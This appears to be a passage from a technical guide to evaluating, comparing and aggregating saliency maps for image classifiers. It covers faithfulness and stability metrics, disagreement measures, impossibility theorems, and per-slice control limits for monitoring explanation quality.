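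The open-source library Quantus computes most of the metrics described here, and its companion MetaQuantus tests the metrics themselves. In a tutorial on both, Hedström (2024) notes that different metrics often give conflicting results for the same model and data. MetaQuantus computes the reliability score that Hedström and colleagues used to compare versions of the weight randomisation test. A high score means that a metric responds appropriately to both slight and drastic disturbances of the images or weights, but it doesn't establish that the metric measures faithfulness, because a measure of brightness might respond the same way.

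### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues combines many of these problems in one experiment. They applied Quantus metrics to 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The backbones were a ResNet-50, a plain vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and six newer networks, most of them transformers that restrict or simplify attention to save computation.

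The pointing game's rankings of methods varied with the backbone. The average correlation between backbones was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48); it would be 1 if the choice of backbone made no difference. The correlation was only 0.17 between the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a simplified form of attention.

Average faithfulness correlation lay between −0.072 and 0.085 for all methods and backbones, partly because of the test settings. Each test replaced 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent, scattered at random. Such a small change barely affects the output, and the sums of the scores in different random sets are nearly the same. Each image also had only 20 sets. Correlations over 20 unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, and Nishankar and colleagues measured 0.22 to 0.25 across images, so the metric was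 close to pure noise for a single image.

The averages are harder to interpret. Averaging over 1,000 independent images should reduce the noise to about 0.007, but some of the averages are ten times as large. The fixed seed may have produced similar errors on every image, or a few methods may have had a small real effect on particular backbones. A Friedman test gives better evidence because it ranks the methods on each backbone and checks whether some rank consistently higher than others. It found no consistent order for faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57). With only eight backbones, the test could miss moderate differences, so this result does not prove that the methods are equally faithful.

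Nishankar and colleagues limit the conclusion to their settings, which used a fifth of the default number of random sets. In ImageNet experiments with other settings, Stassin and colleagues found that faithfulness correlation ranked the methods much as the faithfulness estimate did, with a $\tau$ of 0.82 and 0.73, so the metric may be more informative when it removes larger regions. In the experiments by Nishankar and colleagues, the faithfulness estimate separated the methods somewhat better than faithfulness correlation did, but its scores conflicted across backbones. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on the ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a transformer that mixes local and global attention.

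The localisation results show that a saturated metric can hide errors. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on three backbones because its brightest pixel always fell inside the large box around the object. When Nishankar and colleagues instead measured the share of the map's scores inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored only 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 on those backbones, where a random map would score 0.18. No method exceeded 0.60 on this metric, and VarGrad now equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones. Grad-CAM did poorly on both metrics with EfficientViT-B2, scoring below a random point in the pointing game and only 0.27 with the outlines.

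In the stability results, a few images can dominate an average. Grad-CAM++ had an average max-sensitivity of 0.19 on the ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. The method divides by a term that can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other, and the weights then become enormous. Nishankar and colleagues repeated the measurement on 100 images with their own implementation:

| Backbone, Grad-CAM++ | Median | Mean | Highest value | Maps without a usable result |
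|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.03 | 18.1 | 523 | 12 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.77 | 1.53 | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.71 | 276 | 23,000 | 16 |

By the median, Grad-CAM++ is still less stable on ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-50, but by a factor of about 11 instead of the 90 that the original averages suggest. On EfficientViT-B1, a single image accounts for nearly the whole mean. On MaxViT-S the median looks acceptable, but it covers only the 22 images for which the method produced a usable map (last column).

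Plain Grad-CAM's average max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 also changed, from an ordinary-looking 1.94 in the main experiment to 0.27 in the second, which used different software and a different target layer. That difference is as large as many of the differences between methods.

The main results come from a single seed, and max-sensitivity used only three disturbed copies per image, so it probably underestimates the worst case. The backbones also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters. Nishankar and colleagues therefore claim to show where methods fail, but not how much of each failure is due to the architecture. The large failures, such as a map that misses the object or no map at all, are convincing, but small differences between neighbouring table cells are not.

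### Choosing and reporting a small set of metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups measure faithfulness directly. Few metrics of any kind have an accepted threshold for a good explanation. The researchers recommend using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings and, when a metric has no accepted threshold, comparing the results with those for random maps. They did not run the metrics, so their review offers no evidence about which work best.

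For most image classifiers, deletion and insertion curves over patches are a sensible core set of metrics, because each can detect errors that the other misses. Computing the curves with two different fills shows whether the result depends on how patches are masked. Infidelity is worth adding if users will read the saliency scores as amounts. A dependence test and a stability test measure properties that deletion doesn't, but a second measure of sparseness adds almost nothing.

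The tester should also avoid judging a method by the quantity it was designed to optimise. For example, occlusion with grey patches has an advantage in a deletion test that replaces patches with grey. Before committing to a primary metric, the tester should try it on the dummy maps, using separate images.

The report should give the score of every control next to that of the map, compare them image by image, and state the median and the spread as well as the mean. It should include the number of seeds and the number of images without a valid map. In this invented example, the figures are average areas over 400 images:

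| Map | Deletion, blurred fill | Deletion, grey fill | Insertion, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline under test | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Centred blob | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Edge detector | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Random patches | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The pipeline clearly beats random patches in every column, but many of its maps may do little more than mark the centre, since the blob comes within 0.05 of the pipeline in all three columns. The tester should check whether the difference remains on images with the object near the edge. With the grey fill, an edge detector that doesn't use the network does better than the pipeline. If the pass rule required the pipeline to beat every control with both fills, the pipeline has failed, and the tester should not drop the grey fill afterwards.

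## Comparing and combining several explanation methods

Several explanation methods may pass the same tests and still mark different regions of the same image. The tester then has to find out how large the disagreement is, what causes it, and whether an average of the maps would be better than any single one.

### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they regard as disagreement between two explanations. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. Most looked at which features came out on top, at their signs and at their order. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in each explanation:

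- Feature agreement is the share of the $k$ features that appear in both lists. For pixels, this is the top-pixel overlap.
- Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two apply to any set of features the user cares about. They are Spearman rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

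Here are invented scores from two methods for five regions of a photograph of a dog:

| Region | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Body | 0.7 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Grass | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ball | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 | 2 |

With $k = 4$, the lists share the head, the body and the grass, so feature agreement is 0.75. Rank agreement is 0.50, because only the head and the grass keep their positions. Sign agreement is also 0.50, because the grass counts against the class in one map and for it in the other. Only the head keeps both its position and its sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. Six of the ten pairs of regions are in the same order in both maps (0.60), and the rank correlation is 0.30.

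The feature agreement of 0.75 is the lowest value possible, since any two lists of four regions out of five share at least three. Two random lists would share a fraction $k/n$ on average, which is 0.80 here. Krishna and colleagues chose five of seven features for one of their datasets, so chance would give an average feature agreement of 0.71. For images, the tester should also compare one method's map of a photograph with the other method's map of an unrelated photograph. If the top-pixel overlap between two methods is 0.45 on the same photograph and 0.40 on different ones (invented numbers), most of it comes from both methods' tendency to highlight the centre.

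The size of the regions being scored may also affect how well methods agree. Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of a ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the image, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001. They suggest that the level of detail may explain the difference, but KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that works much like LIME, so those two should agree anyway. Adding up the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scores within the same segments and comparing them again would show whether the level of detail is responsible.

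### What practitioners do about it

Of the 25 data scientists, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a network that predicts a defendant's risk category from seven features. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose which explanation to rely on, picking KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Neither kind of reason is evidence about the network, and the second is the confirmation bias described earlier.

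Fourteen participants said that they had met disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% use arbitrary rules or do not know what to do, but that figure represents only twelve people. It is still a useful warning, because nearly all of them could have tested the model directly instead.

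### A ranking of networks that changes with the method

Disagreement between methods also affects claims about networks. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that any claim that a network's explanations are stable must name the explanation method. Their ICML position paper includes an experiment with three networks that classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity.

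For the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), only the final layer of each network learned. For the next ten, all the layers could learn. Elangovan and Ting computed maps after epochs 8 and 19, scaled them to between 0 and 1, and kept the pixels above 0.2. They then divided the area marked at both stages by the area marked at either stage. They used the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, and gave rare classes more weight. The table shows this overlap and the Pearson correlation between the full maps:

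| Network | Overlap, Layer-CAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, Layer-CAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under Layer-CAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only the top two places swap, and ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal.

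The swap also depends on the weighting. Tuberculosis accounts for 4% of the test images but 53% of the weighted average. In a second set of figures, apparently unweighted, InceptionV3's lead under Layer-CAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting describe as negligible. DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.127. When only these two networks are compared, the leader changes with the method in just one of the five classes, pneumonia.

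Changing the similarity measure has a larger effect than changing the method. ResNet50V2 ranks first by correlation under both methods, but last by overlap. This may be because overlap favours maps that mark a large area. Two random masks, each covering a share $a$ of the image, are expected to overlap by about $a/(2-a)$, which is 0.67 for masks covering 80% and 0.18 for masks covering 30%. InceptionV3's Layer-CAM maps have the highest overlap and the lowest correlation, as they would if nearly the whole map were above the threshold at both stages. Measuring the average area of the masks would show whether this is the cause.

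The experiment also doesn't show whether the maps differ because the explanation method is unstable or because the network changed. Between the two stages, InceptionV3's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. InceptionV3 improved more, so correct maps of it may well have changed more too. Using only correctly classified images doesn't remove this problem, because a network can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. Covering the same image regions at both stages would have helped to distinguish the two causes.

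Elangovan and Ting applied Layer-CAM and Grad-CAM++, both variants of Grad-CAM, to the same layer, so their results can't show how occlusion or Integrated Gradients would rank the networks. But switching between even these two similar methods lowered one network's score by 17% and changed another's by only 1%. That difference is enough to support the paper's narrower advice to name the method in every claim about stability and to test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations before making a general claim.

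Elangovan and Ting also propose a score that subtracts the variance across methods from the average stability. This penalty is tiny, because a drop of 0.134 between two methods gives a variance of 0.0045. With equal weights for the two terms, the overlaps in the table give 0.706 for InceptionV3 and 0.694 for DenseNet201. The paper reports 0.675 and 0.736, which reverses the order, apparently because it uses the unweighted overlaps. Listing each method's score separately avoids the problem.

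### How to combine maps

Aggregation merges the maps of several methods into one:

1. Compute all the maps for the same image and target class, each with a fixed pipeline.
2. Discard the methods that fail the dependence checks. A method that returns the outline of the photograph whatever the network has learned would add that outline to the average.
3. Bring the maps to the same resolution and scale. Decide whether to keep negative scores, and treat all the maps alike.
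4. Combine the scores of each pixel by an average, a weighted average or a consensus rule.
5. Treat the result as a new explanation pipeline and run all the tests on it again.

The scaling in step 3 can determine which method dominates the combined map. A common choice is to divide each map by its sum, so that every map totals 1. If one map puts 0.5 on each of two pixels and another puts 0.02 on each of 50, the first map's two pixels average at least 0.25 each, while a pixel that only the second map marks averages 0.01. A viewer who looks at the brightest spots will see only pixels that the first method marked. Replacing scores with ranks gives both methods equal weight in the order, but it discards the size of the scores and turns tiny differences in the background into differences in rank.

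Taking the median score for each pixel limits the influence of a single outlier. If three methods score a pixel at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.0, the mean is 0.57 and the median is 0.8. Another consensus rule counts how many methods place the pixel in their top 10%. Both rules can give misleading results when several methods are closely related. If five of six methods are variants of the gradient, they determine the result under either rule, so the tester should first merge each family of methods into one map.

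### Why averaging can reduce the error

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, borrow an argument from machine learning, where the average prediction of several models often beats the typical single model. They assume that there is one true map $T$. For $J$ maps $M_j$ with the average $\bar M$, each error can be split into two parts,

$$M_j - T = (M_j - \bar M) + (\bar M - T).$$

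Squaring both sides and averaging over the maps produces a mixed term, but it disappears because the deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is

$$\|\bar M - T\|^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\|M_j - T\|^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\|M_j - \bar M\|^2.$$

The error of the average map equals the average error of the single maps minus their spread. Here is an invented example with three pixels, of which only the first matters:

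| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Map 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Map 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Map 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Each map has a squared distance of 0.24 from the average, so the error of the average is 0.36 − 0.24 = 0.12. Averaging removes two thirds of the error because the three maps make different mistakes. If all three were copies of map 1, the spread would be zero and the error would stay at 0.36. The methods would agree perfectly and all be wrong about the second pixel, so agreement does not show that a map is correct.

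Disagreement is more informative. The error of the averaged map can't be negative, so the average error of the single maps must be at least as large as their spread. If all three maps in the example are meant to estimate the same thing, a tester can conclude that their average error is at least 0.24 without knowing the truth.

The formula compares the aggregate only with the typical method, not the best one. If one map is exactly right and the other is map 1, the average is (1, 0.3, 0), with an error of 0.09. That is lower than the two maps' average error of 0.18 but higher than the correct map's error of 0. Someone who knows which method is best should use that method.

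### Results of aggregation

Rieger and Hansen averaged the maps of five methods: the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. In a second version, they divided the average at each pixel by the standard deviation across the methods plus a constant, so that disputed pixels receive less weight. To test the maps, they removed segments of ImageNet photographs in order of importance and measured how fast the network's output fell. Higher scores are better:

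| Network | Best single method | Its score | Average | Average divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-101 | Grad-CAM | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Guided Backpropagation | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG-19 | Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The plain average beats the best single method by 3.3 points on ResNet-101 and by at most 1.7 on the other networks, and it only ties with Guided Backpropagation on ResNet-50. The better argument for averaging is that the best single method changes from network to network, as the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues also found, and the average did about as well or better without requiring anyone to know the best method in advance. A different faithfulness test showed less benefit on the small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where the averages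 were about as good as the best single methods on MNIST and somewhat better on Fashion MNIST.

Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference, probably because the constant added to it was large. Rieger and Hansen set the constant to ten times the average standard deviation after trying smaller and larger values. In units of that average, a pixel with no disagreement is divided by 10 and a pixel with twice the average disagreement by 12, which lowers its score by only a sixth.

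These results do not show that the aggregate explains the choice of class. The aggregate includes Guided Backpropagation, which barely depends on the layers that distinguish classes, and a removal test can give a high score to any map that marks the main object. Repeating the experiment without Guided Backpropagation would show how much of the gain remains. A change-of-class check on the aggregate would show whether the outline hides the class-specific part.

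Rieger and Hansen also attacked the maps of a VGG-16 by slightly altering images so that their maps would resemble another image's map. The attack raised the correlation with the intended map by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for an average of LRP, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient, even though the attacker knew how the average was computed. The overlap of the top 10% of pixels rose by 0.40 to 0.49 for the single methods and by 0.24 for the average. Averaging therefore makes an attack less effective but does not prevent it.

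Other researchers choose the combination by a stated criterion. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) require low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity. They developed one procedure that learns a less complex aggregate and another that minimises the sensitivity of an aggregate based on Shapley values. An aggregate built to minimise sensitivity has an unfair advantage in a stability test, so its other properties need separate evidence. According to Elangovan and Ting, AGREE, by Pirie, Wiratunga and Wijekoon, weights the scores by each explanation method's confidence. These weights help only if confidence is related to faithfulness, which a tester can check on images with planted features.

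Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, 2023) change the network instead of the maps by adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective. The developer can then control how much disagreement remains. This may make the network easier to explain, but because training has rewarded agreement, it is no longer independent evidence that the maps are right. The developer still has to measure the faithfulness of the maps and the accuracy of the network.

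### When no single map is the true one

The error formula assumes one true map, but different methods may correctly answer different questions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that some models and inputs have more than one correct explanation. For example, Shapley values can differ from a minimal sufficient subset (the smallest set of features that is enough for the prediction) on the same input without either being wrong.

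Take the bicycle network again, whose output falls from 0.9 to 0.1 only when the wheel and the handlebar are both gone. Occlusion gives each cue a score of 0, while Shapley values give each a score of 0.4:

| Removed | Actual drop | Occlusion (0, 0) | Shapley (0.4, 0.4) | Average (0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Handlebar | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

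Occlusion correctly gives the effect of removing one cue, and the Shapley values correctly give the effect of removing both. Averaging the two maps gives the wrong value in every row because it mixes answers to different questions, although the average's squared error is never larger than the mean of the two maps' squared errors.

This objection doesn't apply to averaging within one method, as SmoothGrad does. RISE maps computed with different seeds, for example, all estimate the same quantity, so averaging them gives a better estimate. A tester can usually average over seeds, but needs a reason to believe that different methods estimate the same quantity before averaging over them.

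### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why correct methods can disagree. They show that eight methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LIME, all approximate the network $f$ with a simple model $g$ near the image $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

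Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple (usually linear) models, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\xi$ is a change to the image drawn from a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$. In SmoothGrad the change adds noise to the image, and in occlusion it removes one part. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the saliency scores.

Under their "no free lunch" theorem, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other, with an error of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the worst-case error of the best simple model over all inputs. Consider $f(x) = x^2$ between 0 and 1, with straight lines as the simple models. The tangent at 0 is almost exact near 0 but off by 1 at $x = 1$. Every straight line is off by at least 1/8 somewhere in the interval. An average of straight lines is also a straight line, so averaging several explanations doesn't avoid the problem.

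The theorem requires an error measure that is zero only when the two models match. It is uninformative if the network is itself one of the simple models, because $d$ is then zero. It also doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood contains any image a user would care about. Han and colleagues list Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT as outside their framework. Elangovan and Ting cite the theorem to explain why Layer-CAM and Grad-CAM++ rank networks differently, but it does not cover Grad-CAM++.

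In experiments on tables of health and credit data, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LIME did best when the test replaced features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise. Han and colleagues therefore advise users to decide which changes they care about before choosing a method. They also recommend the gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous data, because these return the weights $w_i$ of a linear model, whereas the others return $w_i x_i$. This advice is debatable for images, since $w_i x_i$ is the effect of replacing a pixel with zero in such a model, and many users want to know what would happen if something in the image were missing.

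*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stricter result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the network's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of functions that each depend on one pixel, every pixel gets the score that its own function would give it.

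A complete method may not show whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise or lower the class score. For example, suppose two networks each take a single pixel as input, and both return 0 for the black baseline and 1 for the pixel's current value of 0.5. The first is $f(x) = 2x$, which keeps rising. The second rises to 1.2 at $x = 0.4$ and then falls with a slope of −2. Any complete method gives the pixel a score of 1 in both networks, although brightening it slightly raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second.

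The general theorem covers every test that decides between two such local behaviours from the saliency scores alone. Let its sensitivity and specificity be the lowest rates at which it correctly recognises any model with the one behaviour and any model with the other. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing. The theorem needs two assumptions. The pixel must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user asks about. The class of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour within this range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large ReLU networks generally satisfy the second assumption.

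For any score, the proof constructs a network that has the chosen local behaviour and receives that score from every complete and linear method with that baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can therefore agree exactly on a pixel and still reveal nothing about how the network's output responds when that pixel changes slightly. Averaging or comparing their scores can't recover this information.

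These are worst-case results, and the methods may work better on trained networks than on the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks each for the image datasets MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range and tested whether the scores predicted the direction or the size of the effect. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed about as well as guessing. In theory, the gradient does succeed if the change is small enough. The experiment changed only single pixels, so it does not show how well the methods would predict the effect of changing a whole region.

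The theorem also doesn't rule out answering questions by testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on altered inputs. In a worst-case example with ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of networks that are sensitive to a small change, without false alarms, if the network's output can't change too abruptly. Questions about a region often need far fewer runs. For example, a user can find out how blurring one region affects the output with a single extra run.

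*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that a single explanation is informative about the model only when combined with an assumption that the model is simple or robust. A map is therefore more useful when reported with a measurement of its stability.

Combining the maps of several networks has another limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models rely on different features. If one network recognises boats by the hull and another by the water, an average of their maps shows what such networks tend to use, but understanding the deployed network requires its own map.

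### When to combine, show or withhold maps

The tester can decide in advance what happens to the maps in each case:

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| A method fails the dependence check or does no better than the controls for faithfulness | Withhold its maps and leave it out of every average |
| The methods pass and answer the same question, and their average beats each of them on new images | Show the average, with the spread beside it |
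| The methods pass but answer different questions | Show the maps side by side, each labelled with its question |
| The methods answer the same question but disagree strongly on this image | Test the disputed regions, and withhold the maps if the result is unclear |

A label should describe the question in ordinary words, such as "effect of covering this area with a blur" or "effect of very small changes in brightness", because the method's name alone won't help a doctor understand why two maps differ. If the average in the second row does not beat its members, the tester should use the best single method, which is easier to describe and test.

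When maps disagree about a region, blurring it and measuring the change in the network's output is a better test than counting how many maps mark it. In an invented example, one map of a chest X-ray marks the lower left lung and another marks a tag in the corner. Blurring the lung region lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia by 2 percentage points, blurring the tag lowers it by 41, and blurring random regions of the same size lowers it by 3. The network depends on the tag, so the map that marks only the lung should not be shown as an explanation of this prediction. The tester should also blur both regions together, in case the network can use either one when the other is missing.

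The tester should use validation images to set the limit for strong disagreement. The tester groups the images by how well the methods agree and measures, for each group, how much more the marked regions matter to the network than random regions do. If the difference disappears below a top-pixel overlap of 0.3, for instance, 0.3 is a reasonable limit. If the difference is equally large at every level of agreement, disagreement does not predict bad maps for this network, and withholding maps because of it would only deprive users of valid ones.

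## Tracking explanation metrics across operating conditions

An explanation pipeline that passes its tests on one set of images may fail when the lighting, the camera or the hospital changes. Suppose a network reads chest X-rays from two hospitals, and the tester measures stability as the overlap between the top pixels in an image's saliency map and those in the map of a slightly noisy copy. If the average overlap is 0.75 for 900 images from the first hospital and 0.30 for 100 images from the second (invented numbers), the average over the whole test set is 0.705. That would meet a minimum of 0.65, even though the maps at the second hospital are too unstable to use.

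A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the car industry, where it covers restrictions such as environment, region and time of day. The European aviation regulator applies it to any AI-based system. A full description lists the parameters, their permitted ranges and how they affect one another, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. For an X-ray network, the parameters might include the hospital, the scanner model and the patient's age.

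### Dividing the domain into slices

A slice is a subset of the images that share one operating condition, such as rain or a particular camera. The procedure for tracking explanation metrics is:

1. Divide the images into slices by lighting, weather, sensor and site.
2. Freeze the explanation pipeline, including the seed, the baseline image and the normalisation.
3. Compute stability, faithfulness, localisation and the agreement between at least two methods in every slice.
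4. Score random maps in every slice too, because the chance level changes with the images.
5. Set limits for each slice from reference data.
6. Repeat the measurements after every change of model, software or sensor, and at regular intervals on new images.

Without step 2, a change of settings can look like a change in the model. *TriGuard* (2025) measures how unstable an explanation is by the distance between two Integrated Gradients maps of the same image, one computed with a black baseline and the other with a blurred copy of the image as the baseline. The network and the image are the same for both maps, so the distance comes entirely from the choice of baseline. A software update that replaced one baseline with the other might therefore trigger alarms for every slice at once.

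Three kinds of lighting, four of weather, three cameras and five sites make 180 combinations, and most of them would contain few images or none. Slicing by one condition at a time is more practical, with extra slices for combinations known to be dangerous, such as rain at night. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensor defects and changes in external conditions from semantic shifts, in which familiar objects look different. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer images may be used on people in winter clothes. Weather logs don't record clothing, so somebody has to label the images to create that slice.

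Some images will belong to no planned slice. Christensen and colleagues offer a way to recognise them from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The degree to which a new condition $x$ belongs to the domain is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big).$$

If two recorded conditions contribute 0.5 and 0.4 (invented numbers) and the others contribute nothing, the result is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.70$. The condition being checked is inside the domain if this value reaches a calibrated threshold. The tester should keep images from outside the domain in a separate group, because they would distort the averages of the planned slices. Being inside the domain means only that similar conditions are on record, not that the network or its maps work there.

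When a slice has too few real images, testers can add artificial ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) to photographs at five levels of severity. Each corrupted photograph has a clean original, so testers can compare maps of the same scene. However, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur covers only 56.4% of the range of visible change and misses much of the mildest and strongest blur. Sampling severity continuously avoids these gaps. Artificial fog may still differ from the fog a real camera records, so testers should replace the artificial images once they have enough real ones.

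### Setting control limits

A metric varies from image to image, so the average of a slice will move a little even when nothing has changed. Control limits show how much movement to expect. If the reference images have a mean of $\bar m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the usual limits for the average of $n$ new images are

$$\bar m \pm 3\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose that the mean overlap is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.17 (invented numbers). With 100 images, the standard error is $0.17/10 = 0.017$ and the limits lie 0.05 either side of the mean. With 25 images, the standard error doubles and the limits lie 0.10 either side. The invented results below use the same standard deviation in every slice:

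| Slice | Images | Reference | New | Limit (±) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 400 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.026 | No |
| Day, rain | 100 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.051 | No |
| Night, dry | 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.051 | Yes |
| Night, rain | 25 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.102 | No |

The average over all 625 images falls by only 0.016, within its limit of 0.020, so a tester who looked only at this average would miss the change at night. Both night slices fall by 0.08, but one has only 25 images, too few to distinguish that fall from chance. A test on 25 images would detect a true fall of 0.10 only about half the time, while a test on 100 images would almost always detect it.

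These limits assume that the reference mean is exact. If it is estimated from $n_0$ images, the standard error becomes $s\sqrt{1/n + 1/n_0}$. With 100 images in each sample, the limits widen from ±0.05 to ±0.07. The limits also assume that the images are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. Suppose that 100 frames come from five drives, with 20 frames each, and that the scores of two frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 frames then carry as much information as $100/(1 + 19 \times 0.3) \approx 15$ independent ones, and the limits should be ±0.13. Taking a few frames from each of many drives, or one image per patient, is better.

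Many slices mean many chances of a false alarm. If a tester checks 20 independent slices at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

Three-standard-error limits produce a false alarm in about 0.27% of checks when the averages are normally distributed, which lowers the probability of at least one false alarm across 20 slices to 5%. Tracking four independent metrics per slice would raise it to 19%. The tester can require a second sample to confirm each alarm, although this causes a delay. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), which used tabular data, a common input monitor raised sporadic alerts before the experiment introduced any drift, and the alerts did not become more frequent as the drift grew. The tester can estimate the false alarm rate by running the whole procedure on several batches of unchanged data.

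Control limits detect change, but they don't show whether the maps were good enough in the first place. The rainy night slice could stay at 0.58 for years without an alarm. So each slice also needs a minimum score that doesn't depend on its history, such as a margin above the score of random maps.

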